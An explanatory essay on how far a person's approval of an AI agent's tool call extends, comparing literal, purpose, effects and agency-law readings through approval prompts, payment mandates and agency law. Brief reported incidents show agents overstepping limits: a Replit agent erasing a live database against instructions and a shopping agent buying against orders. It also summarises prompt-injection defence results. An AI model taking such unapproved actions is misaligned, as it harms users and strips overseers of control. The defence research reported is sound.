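# What a Human Approval of an AI Agent's Action Authorizes

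## What happens when a person approves an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as changing files, running commands, sending messages and placing orders. The model itself produces only text. To take an action, it writes a tool call, which is a request to run a named program or service with specific inputs, called parameters. The software then carries out the request. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes a customer-support agent with a tool named `cancel_order`, whose only parameter is the order number.

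Many products pause the agent before some of these calls and ask a person to approve them. The reason is clear with coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. GitHub reminds users of its Copilot agent that a shell command can do anything the user's own account can do, including deleting files and publishing code. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production use and found that, as of April 2026, 15 of them asked for approval during a run.

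An approval is the decision that lets the proposed call go ahead. The person gives it with a click or a key press, based on the text of a command, a sentence about its purpose, and some expectation of what will happen. Usually these agree. When they differ, it is unclear which of them the person approved, and often the agent has already acted.

### How the software pauses and what it shows

OpenAI's guide breaks the pause into four steps. First, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. It then returns the list of interruptions with a saved copy of the run's state. The developer's application approves or rejects each pending item, and the same run resumes from the saved state. The developer can store the state and return to it later, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a kind of approval gate that can hold a task for months or years. The saved request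 stays the same during that time, even as the files, prices and people it concerns change.

The person sees a short prompt. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, reproduces a typical one. The heading, "Bash command", names the tool (Bash is a common shell). The prompt then shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question about whether to proceed. The agent writes the description to explain the command. The command runs whatever script the project has filed under the name "test", and the prompt does not display that script. An approver who wants to know what will happen has to trust the description, trust the project, or read the script.

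Developers can change how much the approval prompt shows. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, prints the tool's name and arguments by default, and developers can add a custom view that makes a long script, for example, easier to read. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, if that view fails to load, Inspect rejects the call instead of letting the approver decide from a plainer display. Under this design, whether an approval is good depends partly on what the approver saw.

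The choices offered at an approval prompt are fairly standard. *Permission modes*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its own agent, lists four: allow once, allow for the session, always allow, and reject. The middle two create a standing approval, which covers later actions of a stated kind as well as the one on the screen. Some products also let the user edit the action. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer change a call's parameters before it runs. By default, its software then attaches a note telling the model that a human replaced the call. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because heavy changes may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. Most prompts in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, do not allow editing, so Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* tells the user to reject the call and say what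 should change.

Users can also attach a comment to their answer in Claude Code. The model receives a comment on a "no" as the reason for the refusal, but it receives a comment on a "yes" only after the action has run. So if a user presses "yes" and types "but only the build folder", the software runs the command unchanged, and the model receives the comment afterwards.

### How much one "yes" takes in

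The narrowest approval covers a single tool call. Inspect enforces this limit strictly for outside agents that reach its tools from a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. By default, a tool runs once for each proposal, with the approved arguments. If the approver changed the arguments, only the changed version may run.

An approval can also cover more than one action. The second answer in the Claude Code prompt is "yes, and don't ask again" for `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code saves that rule and applies it to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds the project and its history. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar choice between approving the exact command and approving any command that starts the same way. For web access, an approval covers one host but not its subdomains. For files,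 it covers one file or a folder, and reading and editing need separate approvals.

In Snowflake's product, approval for the session covers every use of the tool during that session. OpenAI's kit for building agents has an equivalent setting, which approves the same tool for the rest of a run. How much this permits depends on the tool. Free use of a calendar tool permits far less than free use of a coding agent's terminal tool, which can typically run any command. Microsoft gives this as its reason for judging each command separately.

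A person can also approve a plan. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older version of Anthropic's browser agent first lists the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, the agent works on its own within those limits, though it still asks before certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option normally reads "Yes, and use auto mode". With one key, the user approves the plan and, according to Anthropic, switches the session to a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and the routine prompts stop.

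The broadest thing a person can approve is a wider permission. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox where it has no network access and can write only to the current project. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. A person who approves such a request is agreeing more to lift a restriction than to the particular edit or command.

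Wang and colleagues object that "always allow" silently expands what the agent may do, and that products rarely offer a way to reduce it again. Claude Code partly addresses this. According to Anthropic's documentation, it offers the broader answers only when the prompt can display everything they would allow, which guards against hidden scope. Still, the prompt displays a pattern such as `npm test *`, so the user approves later commands that match it without having read them.

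Increasingly, nobody reads approval requests, because a program grants or refuses them in a person's place. All three of the main coding products discussed here now include such an automated approver. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode unless the user or the organization has arranged otherwise. Codex can send its requests to a separate reviewing agent. According to OpenAI, that agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Microsoft offers a language model that judges requests and sends the person any it does not approve. In these set-ups, the human approval that matters may be the choice of mode, made once, long before the action.

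The principal is the person the agent acts for, and the approver is whoever answers the prompt. They are often the same person, but in Cloudflare's example of an expense claim, one person files the claim and another approves it. A manager steps in if the request goes unanswered for too long.

### Four readings of the same approval

Let *c* be a tool call with its parameters, *d* the description that accompanies it, and *s* the state of everything the call touches or depends on, such as the files on a disk or the balance of an account. Let *E*(*c*, *s*) be the set of effects of running *c* in *s*. Suppose a person reads *d* and approves *c*, and the agent later runs a call *c′*, which may differ from *c*, in whatever state *s* holds at that time. Does the approval cover that run?

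- Literal reading: the approval covers *c′* only if *c′* = *c*, parameters included. Neither the description nor the effects enter into it.
- Purpose reading: the description states a purpose, *P*(*d*). The approval covers *c′* if *E*(*c′*, *s*) achieves that purpose and contains nothing of consequence that the purpose does not need.
- Effects reading: let *F* be the effects that the approver could foresee when approving, given the prompt and what he or she already knew. The approval covers *c′* only so far as *E*(*c′*, *s*) falls within *F*.
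- Agency-law reading: the approval covers *c′* if a loyal agent, at the moment of acting, would reasonably take the principal to want it. The name comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others.

In the purpose reading, "need" means that the call does the job without doing much else. It can't mean strict necessity, because there are a dozen ways to delete a folder and no single one of them is necessary. In the effects reading, what the approver "could foresee" depends on the information available to them, so clicking without looking does not shrink *F*. Because a command generally runs as a whole, an agent deciding whether to proceed must check whether all of *E*(*c′*, *s*) lies within *F*, even if someone judging the result afterwards may call part of it covered and part not.

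The effects reading also has a strict and a loose version. In the strict version, it limits the literal reading, so the approval covers the same call and only its foreseeable effects. In the loose version, it stands alone, and the approval covers any call with foreseeable effects. The comparison below uses the loose version because combining the two readings would make it hard to tell whether a result is due to the effects or the wording.

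The agency-law reading has no simple formula because it draws on the call, the description, earlier conversations, and whatever the agent has learned about *s* since. It also depends on the principal's wishes, whereas the effects reading depends on the approver's foresight. When a manager approves an employee's request, the principal and the approver are different people.

### One command in two projects

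*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes the readings well. It involves `make`, a common program for building software. `make` reads a project file called the Makefile, which lists named jobs and the commands for each. Typing `make clean` runs whatever commands the Makefile lists under "clean". By convention, these delete the files left over from earlier builds.

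A user asks a coding agent to remove the build files and recompile. The agent proposes running `make clean` and then `make`, which compiles the code. In one project, `make clean` deletes only the `build/` folder, which the next compilation will recreate. In another, with a different Makefile, the same command deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. Wu and colleagues, who study automated approvers, use this example to show that an approver that has only the command's text receives identical input in both projects. A person could be in the same position. The prompt shows `make clean` and the description "Remove build files", and the person approves.

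On every reading, the approval covers what happened in the ordinary project. In the other project, *c* and *d* are identical, but a different Makefile changes *s* and therefore *E*(*c*, *s*).

On the literal reading, the approval still covers the command, because the person approved `make clean` and `make clean` ran. The contents of the Makefile are not among the call's parameters, so the literal reading does not count them as part of the action. If it were extended to the files a command uses, as one might argue it should be, it would no longer be obvious where to stop.

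On the purpose reading, the approval does not cover the command. The purpose was to clear out old build files and compile again, and deleting the source code defeats that purpose because it leaves nothing to compile.

The effects reading depends on what this approver could have known. Most people who see `make clean` could foresee losing a build folder but not the source code, so deleting the source code lies outside *F* and the approval does not cover it. But if the approver wrote that Makefile, or had it open in the next window, the deletion was foreseeable and the approval covers it.

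Under the agency-law reading, whether the agent acted within the approval depends on what it could reasonably have believed the user wanted. Two agents could delete the source code by running the same command in the same project, and only one of them would have acted within the approval. An agent that had read the Makefile could not reasonably have believed that the user wanted the source code deleted, even though the user had approved the command. If the agent had not read the Makefile, the answer depends on whether a loyal agent in its place would have read it before running the command.

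In the reverse case, the user approves `make clean` in the ordinary project, and the agent deletes the folder with `rm -r build` instead. This removes exactly the files the user expected to lose. The approval does not cover this on the literal reading, because *c′* is a different call, but it does on the purpose and effects readings. It probably does on the agency-law reading too, unless the agent had some sign that the user cared about the method, such as the user's refusal of an `rm` command ten minutes earlier.

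Current products differ in how they handle the substitute command. In Visual Studio Code, `rm` requires approval by default, even if the user has approved `make clean`. Claude Code's saved rules likewise match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that they do not cover the same program invoked in another form. But in Claude Code's mode for accepting file edits automatically, an `rm` inside the project folder generally runs without a prompt.

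| Reading | `make clean` deletes the source code | A different command deletes only the build folder |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Covered | Not covered |
| Purpose | Not covered | Covered |
| Effects | Not covered, unless the approver could have known | Covered |
| Agency-law | Not covered if the agent knew, or should have checked | Covered, unless the agent had reason to think the method mattered |

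The readings in the table can't be ranked from narrow to broad, because the literal and purpose readings each authorize things the other doesn't. The literal reading authorizes only the approved act, whatever its effects, so it excludes a harmless substitute but permits the approved act even if it destroys the project. The purpose reading lets the agent choose a different act but restricts the effects. A designer who switches from one reading to the other therefore loses one protection and gains another.

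The purpose and effects readings agree in both columns here, but they too can differ. Suppose a proper recompile also requires emptying a cache that the whole team shares, and the approver had no way of knowing this. The purpose reading covers emptying the cache because the recompile requires it, but the effects reading does not because the approver could not foresee it. If the approver instead knows that an old log file in the build folder will be deleted along with the folder, only the effects reading covers that loss, since the recompile does not require it.

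### Three questions inside "authorized"

Choosing among the readings is hard partly because people use "authorized" for at least three separate questions: whether the agent may act, whether the act binds the person, and who is to blame if it goes wrong.

Suppose a customer asks OpenAI's order-cancelling agent to cancel order 123, the agent proposes to cancel order 132, and an employee of the shop approves without noticing the error. Before the call runs, the software checks whether the agent may act. It has an approval for this call with this parameter, so it proceeds. Whether the shop is bound is a separate question that concerns other people. The customer who placed order 132 never saw the prompt and may insist on delivery, and what was on the employee's screen might not settle that dispute. Blame is a third question, and it could fall on the company that built an agent that transposes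 digits, the employee who could have caught the mistake, or whoever designed a prompt that shows an order number but no name.

The answers vary independently. An agent may lack permission and still bind its principal. For example, if an agent places an order that the principal had refused, the principal is still bound if its own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent had the power to buy. Lawyers call this apparent authority. An agent may also have permission and still be at fault. On the literal reading, the agent that ran `make clean` in the second project did what the user had approved, but one can still think it should have opened the Makefile first. Nobody outside the project has a claim in that case, so the question of whether the agent bound the user does not arise.

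Approval software mainly records that an action was permitted, and sometimes records nothing more. For agents that run their own tools, UK AISI notes that an approval in Inspect's log means that the call was permitted, not that the agent carried it out. Someone who later cites such a log to show that the user accepted the consequences, or should pay for them, needs a further argument. That argument will depend on what approval is taken to mean, and an interpretation that suits a program that must decide in milliseconds whether to run a command may be a poor fit for a dispute over a lost project.

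## The view that approval covers only the exact action shown

On the literal reading, a person who approves a tool call agrees only to that call with those parameters. Security engineers who design approvals this way worry that the agent may have misunderstood the task, or may be following instructions that a stranger planted in an email it read. In either case, the agent can't be relied on to judge what else the approval covers. The rule can still seem pedantic for routine tasks, since few people care which command clears out a folder.

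UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for people who build such systems, states the view most bluntly. In it, an approval applies to one exact effect in one exact state, and never to a goal. The slides list "approving a goal also approves any reasonable implementation of it" as a common misunderstanding, and that idea is close to the purpose reading.

### Why take an approval literally

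A program can tell whether two calls are identical with very little computation. Deciding whether a call serves the purpose "remove build files" takes a person or a language model, and either can get it wrong. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that ties a user's signature to a single operation, and the paper's implementation adds less than a millisecond to each call.

Because the check needs no judgement, it still works when the agent can't be trusted. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, assume an attacker who controls all of the agent's own software. Their agent can propose an email, but only a separate program, the executor, can send one, and it blocks anything that differs from the approved request. They tested the design on two sets of tasks containing planted text meant to redirect the agent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 31.48% of cases against an unprotected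 agent and in 0.64% against SecureClaw. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 91.65% to zero. With SecureClaw, the agent completed about 61% of AgentDojo's attack-free tasks, down from 70%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of exact approvals, because SecureClaw also keeps private data out of the agent's reach. A program that applies fixed rules issues the approvals, and a person may have to confirm high-risk actions. So the tests are evidence that software can hold an agent to an approved request, but not that people approve the right requests.

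An exact approval can also be checked later. If a log holds both the call that the person approved and the call that ran, an auditor can compare them without asking anyone what they meant. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin similarly advises payment companies that a ticked box is not enough and that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions.

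### How software ties a "yes" to one payment

Suppose an agent manages a household's bills and proposes to pay a heating firm 120 euros for invoice 2081. Designs differ in detail, but the main steps are as follows.

1. The software fixes the complete call and stores it. Nothing stays open for the agent to fill in later. In Ma and Schmid's design, trusted software adds the identity of the user and the session, so the agent cannot choose them.
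2. It writes the call in a standard form, such as `{"amount":"120.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"heating-4417","reference":"invoice-2081","tool":"pay"}`, and computes a digest of that text. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes.
3. The person reads the amount and the payee and approves. Nobody can judge a payment from its digest, so the software displays the payment in words and attaches the approval to the digest.
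4. Just before paying, the program that makes the payment computes the digest again from the call it is about to run. If the two digests differ, it refuses.
5. If they match, it marks the approval as used and runs the stored call once.

Let Canon(*c*) be the standard written form of a call *c*, and let *H* be the function that computes the digest. The approval stores *h* = *H*(Canon(*c*)), and a later call *c′* runs only if *H*(Canon(*c′*)) = *h*. Designers choose *H* so that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same digest. A match therefore means, for practical purposes, that *c′* = *c*, as the literal reading requires. If the agent changes the amount to 120.01 euros, or to 1,200, the digests do not match and the payment does not run.

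The standard form is needed because two programs could write the same payment differently and so compute different digests for it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses a published format that sorts the field names, fixes how numbers appear and removes unnecessary spaces. The language model's output may also vary between runs. The design in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) allows for this variation and makes only the later steps repeatable, from the written form to the signature check.

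The rule that a call runs once matters when, for example, the connection to the bank drops and nobody knows whether the 120 euros left the account. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that uses up the approval before the tool starts and does not restore it if the tool fails. The agent needs a new approval to try again, which is a nuisance, but it cannot pay the bill twice on one approval.

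Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also prove that every protected call that runs has used up an approval for exactly that operation and those arguments, issued earlier in the same task, and that no approval serves two calls. The proof assumes that every such call passes through the checker, that stored values never change and that only trusted software issues approvals. It does not cover the reviewer's judgement, so if the person approves a payment of 1,200 euros by mistake, the system will still make it.

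What goes into the digest is partly a matter of choice. Ma and Schmid include the version of any document the call uses, so an invoice that someone edits after the approval no longer matches. The UT Austin slides add facts about the outside world, such as that nobody has yet attempted a quiz the agent wants to publish, and the program checks those facts again before acting. With these additions, the approval also covers parts of the state *s*, but only the parts that somebody thought to list.

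### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European payment law already applies a version of this view to ordinary payers. For many online payments, the payer's bank or other payment provider must use strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone, to generate an authentication code. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking": the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. Under Article 4, the provider may accept a code only once.

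If the heating firm adds a five-euro fee after the payer has approved 120 euros, the code no longer works and the payer must approve 125. Article 5 also requires providers to protect the information on the payer's screen, because otherwise the payer could approve a code for one payment while looking at another. The EU's banking authority, the EBA, has explained that the regulation does not prescribe a technical solution for the link, so a provider may use a digest or some other method.

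Article 5 adapts the rule for cases where a payer cannot approve one final sum for one payee. When a payer agrees to have an amount blocked on a card, the code is specific to that amount. For a batch of payments, it is specific to the total and to the specified payees. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA pointed out that a batch file might list thousands of accounts. A payer could hardly read such a list. Swapping the amounts for two payees would also leave the total and the payees unchanged, so even under this strict rule the code is not tied to the amount each payee receives.

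The link covers only the amount and the payee, not the goods, the delivery date or the reason for paying. If the heating firm takes the 120 euros and fits the wrong part, the code was still valid. This applies the literal reading to two chosen fields, which makes sense for a payment provider because it can check the amount and the account but not the work done on the boiler.

Yu and colleagues count dynamic linking among the closest precedents for their own protocol, but the older systems assume that the payer deals directly with a trusted app or website. An agent that handles the purchase stands between the two and decides what to show the payer.

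### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses that difference for shopping. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two signed statements of what the agent may do, called mandates, for each purchase. The checkout mandate concerns the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate concerns the money and goes to the companies that supply the payment details and process the payment.

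When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant returns a signed checkout. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a display that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The user sees the final checkout there, confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates. Both contain a digest of the merchant's checkout, which the merchant compares with the checkout it sent. If the cart changes after the user signs, the two no longer match.

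The protocol also has a variant in which the user does not hold the signing key. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that the company providing the agent can sign with its own key after the user consents. This is weaker evidence, because the record then depends on the company's word that the user agreed. More generally, Yu and colleagues say that a user's signature for a specific operation is stronger direct evidence than another party's statement about the user.

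A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance. These set constraints on a future purchase and name the agent's key so that no other agent can use them. Later the agent finds a product, completes the mandates and signs them. The merchant and the payment companies check the finished purchase against each constraint. If a constraint remains unresolved, the merchant can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase. The agent may not use the open mandates for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first.

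In this second mode, the user approves limits rather than the exact action, and the literal check applies to those limits. The agent drafts them after working out what task the user has in mind. How it works that out is outside AP2's scope. The agent therefore still interprets the user, but it does so before the user signs, when the user has a chance to notice a mistake.

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money – can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes the kind of dispute these records have to settle. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have accurate records, but none that connect the charge to the task. AP2 would help because the merchant must have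 a checkout mandate before completing the sale, but Luitel points out that it does not determine who bears the loss.

The gap is clearer if the user did sign something. Suppose she signs an open mandate for a blue cotton shirt under $30, and the agent buys one that meets every constraint but has a slogan across the back and cannot be returned. The signatures establish what she agreed to, but not whether she, the merchant or the agent's provider should pay for a shirt she doesn't want. According to the specification, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but their use in resolving disputes is out of scope.

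A technical protocol like AP2 can hardly be faulted for this, since card networks and courts decide who pays, and AP2's stated aim is to give payment networks evidence that helps them decide. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a card-payments standards body, is also developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what the consumer authorized the agent to do. Still, an exact record can settle what someone approved without settling what follows from that approval, which weakens the claim that such a record makes an approval easy to examine later.

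### What complete parameters can leave out

The literal reading works best for payments, because "120 euros to this account" describes most of what will happen. The text of many other tool calls, such as `make clean`, describes much less of what the call will do.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased the live database of a project by SaaStr, a community for software businesses, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It destroyed records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The UT Austin slides note that no person saw the exact database change before it ran, and offer exact approval as part of the remedy. But the command was `npm run db:push`, and an approver who saw only those words would have learned little more than from the agent's description. The remedy works only if the software first prepares the actual database change and shows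 it to the approver.

Several designs try to do this. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, give tools a preview step that reports what a call would change without making the change. The system in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) treats some parameters as small programs, because the receiving software will interpret them, and requires authorization of their exact effect as well as of the call. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) found that adding predicted effects to the approval record raised the average share of effects it disclosed from about 76% to 92% across 17 test workflows.

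With these improvements, an approval still covers only what the person was shown, but once the digest covers a list of predicted effects, the person is partly approving consequences. The approval is then only as reliable as the prediction. The predictions listed exactly the right effects in 13 of the same 17 workflows.

Each call in a sequence can be acceptable while the combined result is not. A user might allow an agent to read a salary file and to email a colleague, but forbid it to send salaries to anyone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving one action at a time cannot detect this. It proposes tracking where data came from and showing the approver what the pending action would complete. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on combined effects as one of the two main gaps in current systems.

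Exact approval also takes a lot of attention. If an agent makes 200 calls in an afternoon and the user spends ten seconds on each, reviewing them takes more than half an hour, and the last prompt is unlikely to get as much care as the first. Better disclosure can make this worse by adding prompts. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, recording more of the effects also created a demand for additional approvals.

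One response is to require exact approval only for actions that matter. Under the scheme in the UT Austin slides, an agent can read files and make reversible local edits on its own, but it needs exact human approval for emails, grades and software releases, and two people or an emergency procedure before it deletes data. This removes many prompts, but someone whose agent sends forty emails a day would still have to approve each one.

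### Standing approvals with every free parameter bounded

Defenders of the literal reading can reply that a standing approval is acceptable if it fixes each parameter or restricts it to a stated set or range, and also limits how many times the agent may use the approval. A program can check whether a call meets these conditions almost as easily as it can check that two calls are identical.

For the heating firm, such an approval might fix the payee and the currency, allow any amount up to 120 euros, and permit one payment a month for a year. The user has not seen the individual payments but can work out the worst case of 12 × 120 = 1,440 euros. "Always allow payments" sets no limit, so the worst case is an empty account. Claude Code's open-ended rule for `npm test *` doesn't limit the worst case either.

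European law makes similar concessions, though it is less strict about limits. The European Commission's regulation lets providers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to 30 euros, as long as they stay within a running total of 100 euros or five payments in a row. Providers can also skip it for later payments in a series with the same payee and amount, and for payments of any amount to payees on a list that the payer has approved. The comparison with agents is imperfect because the payer still starts each small payment and each payment to a listed payee, and the exceptions remove only the authentication.

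In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose turning permissions written in ordinary language into auditable access rules. In their example, a user who wants an agent to buy a flight could put card details and a budget in the prompt, but the budget would then hold only if the agent obeyed it. They would instead have the agent buy through specific booking services that store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

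Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show how to restrict a value that nobody knows yet. In their main example, an agent must look up Alice's address and send her the public parts of a report once. The policy requires the agent to use whatever address a designated directory returns and to take the text from the tool that removes the private fields. The approval therefore limits where each value comes from rather than stating the value, and the agent can finish the task without choosing a recipient.

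Accepting this reply means giving up a good deal of the original view, since the person no longer approves an exact action that anyone has seen. The limits are still read literally, but the approval doesn't specify what the agent chooses within them. Someone also has to turn the user's wishes into limits, and the software cannot supply a limit that this person forgot. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that without the rule about where the text comes from, their own policy would let the agent send Alice unrelated public material.

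Bounded permissions can also be hard to understand. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file B once and file A once, where the software checks the permissions in that order. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file and the agent then deletes A first, that uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one covers only A. The agent can now delete A a second time, which was forbidden, but it cannot delete B, which was part of the job. They wrote 51 revisions to test for such problems. Their checks certified all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls and none of the 30 that broke at least one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on how often the agent may send Alice's report breaks no legitimate sequence, but it permits a second approved send. A person who clicks "allow" on a wider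 rule would need help spotting both blocked tasks and extra permissions.

Even a carefully bounded approval can permit a payment that is wrong. Suppose the heating bill for March is 60 euros and the agent pays 119. The payee, the currency, the amount and the number of payments are all within the limits, so the approval covers it. The user could have added a rule that each payment must match an invoice, but did not think of it. He will complain that he approved paying heating bills, and that no bill was for 119 euros. To agree with him, one has to consider the purpose of the approval as well as its parameters.

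## The view that approval covers whatever the stated purpose requires

On the purpose reading, the user never approved the payment of 119 euros, because paying a 60-euro bill did not require the other 59. The same reading also lets the agent add a customer number to the payment's message field without a new approval if the heating firm starts asking for one, because the firm can't otherwise match the payment to the bill.

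### Why instructions leave things out

The best argument for the purpose reading is that nobody can write complete instructions. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text for law students, gives the example of asking someone to repair a car's brakes. The owner hardly needs to authorize using a half-inch socket or specify which way to turn it, but the request would not cover opening a laboratory to develop new brakes. Most of the repairer's work falls between these extremes, and the owner has not mentioned any of it.

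Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that lawyers and computer scientists share the problem of under-specification. They argue that in any sufficiently complex setting, it is impractical and perhaps impossible to list every acceptable action or constraint. Their example is an agent told to send a document by overnight mail, but not which service to use. If the agent stops to ask about the service, then the envelope, then the collection time, delegating the task saves the person little or no effort.

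A standing approval with limits on each parameter, which a defender of the literal reading could propose, works only if the user knows in advance which choices will come up. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research on controlling what agents can reach and do, note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives the task, and that the agent may discover a file or switch to another tool only after seeing intermediate results. More careful drafting of the approval can't solve this. For example, users often ask a coding agent to fix a crash partly because they don't know which files are at fault.

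### "Necessary or incidental"

The law of agency has long dealt with incomplete instructions. The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute (ALI) that courts often cite. Under section 2.02(1), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply. It also has authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. The agency-law reading covers how a loyal agent arrives at that understanding. The purpose reading is modeled on the words "necessary or incidental".

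In law, express authority is the power to do what the principal expressly directed, and implied authority is the power to do what goes with it. In Open Casebook's example, a driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. A console might make the trip more enjoyable, but the driver doesn't need one to deliver the package.

The *Restatement* illustrates the section with several short cases. In one, an owner employs an auctioneer to sell goods. The auctioneer may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things. In another, an antiques dealer employs a buyer to make contracts for antiques. Open Casebook leaves students to answer whether the buyer may sign a written purchase agreement, but the answer seems clearly to be yes. Signing is an ordinary way to make such a contract, and a buyer who couldn't sign would need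 the dealer at every sale.

In the third, harder case, the adult members of a family each own a share in a piece of land. They authorize the head of the family to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber there under a lease. The question in the illustration is whether authority to settle "by itself" implies authority to give him the land, with no other sign that the family would agree. It probably does not, because the relatives entrusted her with the lawsuit, and the land is worth more to them.

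Yet transferring the land would achieve the purpose, and might be the quickest way to do so. If the man refuses every other offer, the transfer is necessary to settle the lawsuit, but she should still go back to the family first. An act can therefore be the only way to achieve the stated purpose and still fall outside the agent's authority. The auctioneer's and the antiques buyer's extra acts are different because they are routine parts of the job and commit the principal to nothing beyond the sale or purchase already requested. In all three cases, implied authority covers the ordinary steps toward what the principal asked for, but doesn't let the agent give up something the principal had not put at stake.

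ALI's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reproduces a supporting comment on the section. According to the comment, a principal who wants something done naturally also wants the agent to take the necessary steps and "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". Giving away the land is not a usual way to settle a dispute over timber.

The limit applies fairly directly to software. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free enough disk space for a build to run. Emptying a folder of temporary files is an ordinary step. Deleting the user's photographs would free more space, and may be the only deletion that frees enough if the temporary files are small, but the approval still doesn't cover it. The purpose reading has to include this limit on scale, or it lets the agent do too much.

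An explicit limit also takes priority over the purpose. In a fuller version of the courier example, the principal allows up to $100 and wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m. One service costs $95 and the postal service costs $75. Riedl and Desai think an agent who chose the more expensive service because of recent problems with the mail would probably be acting reasonably and within its authority. An agent who spent $150 would have exceeded its authority and might have to pay the extra $50 itself.

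That last point shows where the comparison with human agents weakens. Riedl and Desai stress that liability for unauthorized acts is part of how the law restrains human agents, but a program has no money to lose. The phrase "usual and ordinary" also depends on a trade having settled habits. Auctioneers developed theirs over centuries, but a coding agent's usual way of working may change with the next release.

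### An agreed scope of autonomy

A purpose often leaves out how much the person is willing to pay. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, after taxes and fees, as an example of an agent exceeding its user's wishes. If the purpose was to get eggs, the purchase achieved it.

One remedy is to agree on the limits before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behavior, requires a "scope of autonomy" that both the user and the agent understand. This scope should define which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects, such as spending money or using data, are acceptable, and when the agent must stop for clarification or approval.

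In OpenAI's example, a user asks the agent to book a business trip, with flights from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March and a hotel near Canary Wharf, using a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent replies with a list: the flights, which it assumes should be non-stop; three nights in a hotel; transfers and local transport; a total budget of $4,000; and all bookings made within 24 hours. It then asks whether this is right.

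If the user says yes, the agent may choose the airline, the hotel and the car firm. A suitcase fee would presumably count as incidental, as long as the total stays under $4,000. An itinerary at $4,200 is outside the scope, even if it saves the traveller a night in an airport. OpenAI allows no exception for actions that seem to be in the user's best interest, so the agent has to tell the user and ask for a wider scope.

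So the *Model Spec* treats an approval as covering whatever serves the agreed sub-goals within a fixed boundary, and nothing past it. This combines the purpose reading inside the boundary with something close to the literal reading at its edge. The form OpenAI suggests for recording a scope has the same mixture. A program can check the fields for the permitted tools, any constraints on those tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, but somebody has to interpret the free-text field for further details. Every scope must expire, and if the agent passes work to other agents, they must keep to the same scope. Certain high-risk activities, such as hacking or acquiring resources, need explicit authorization.

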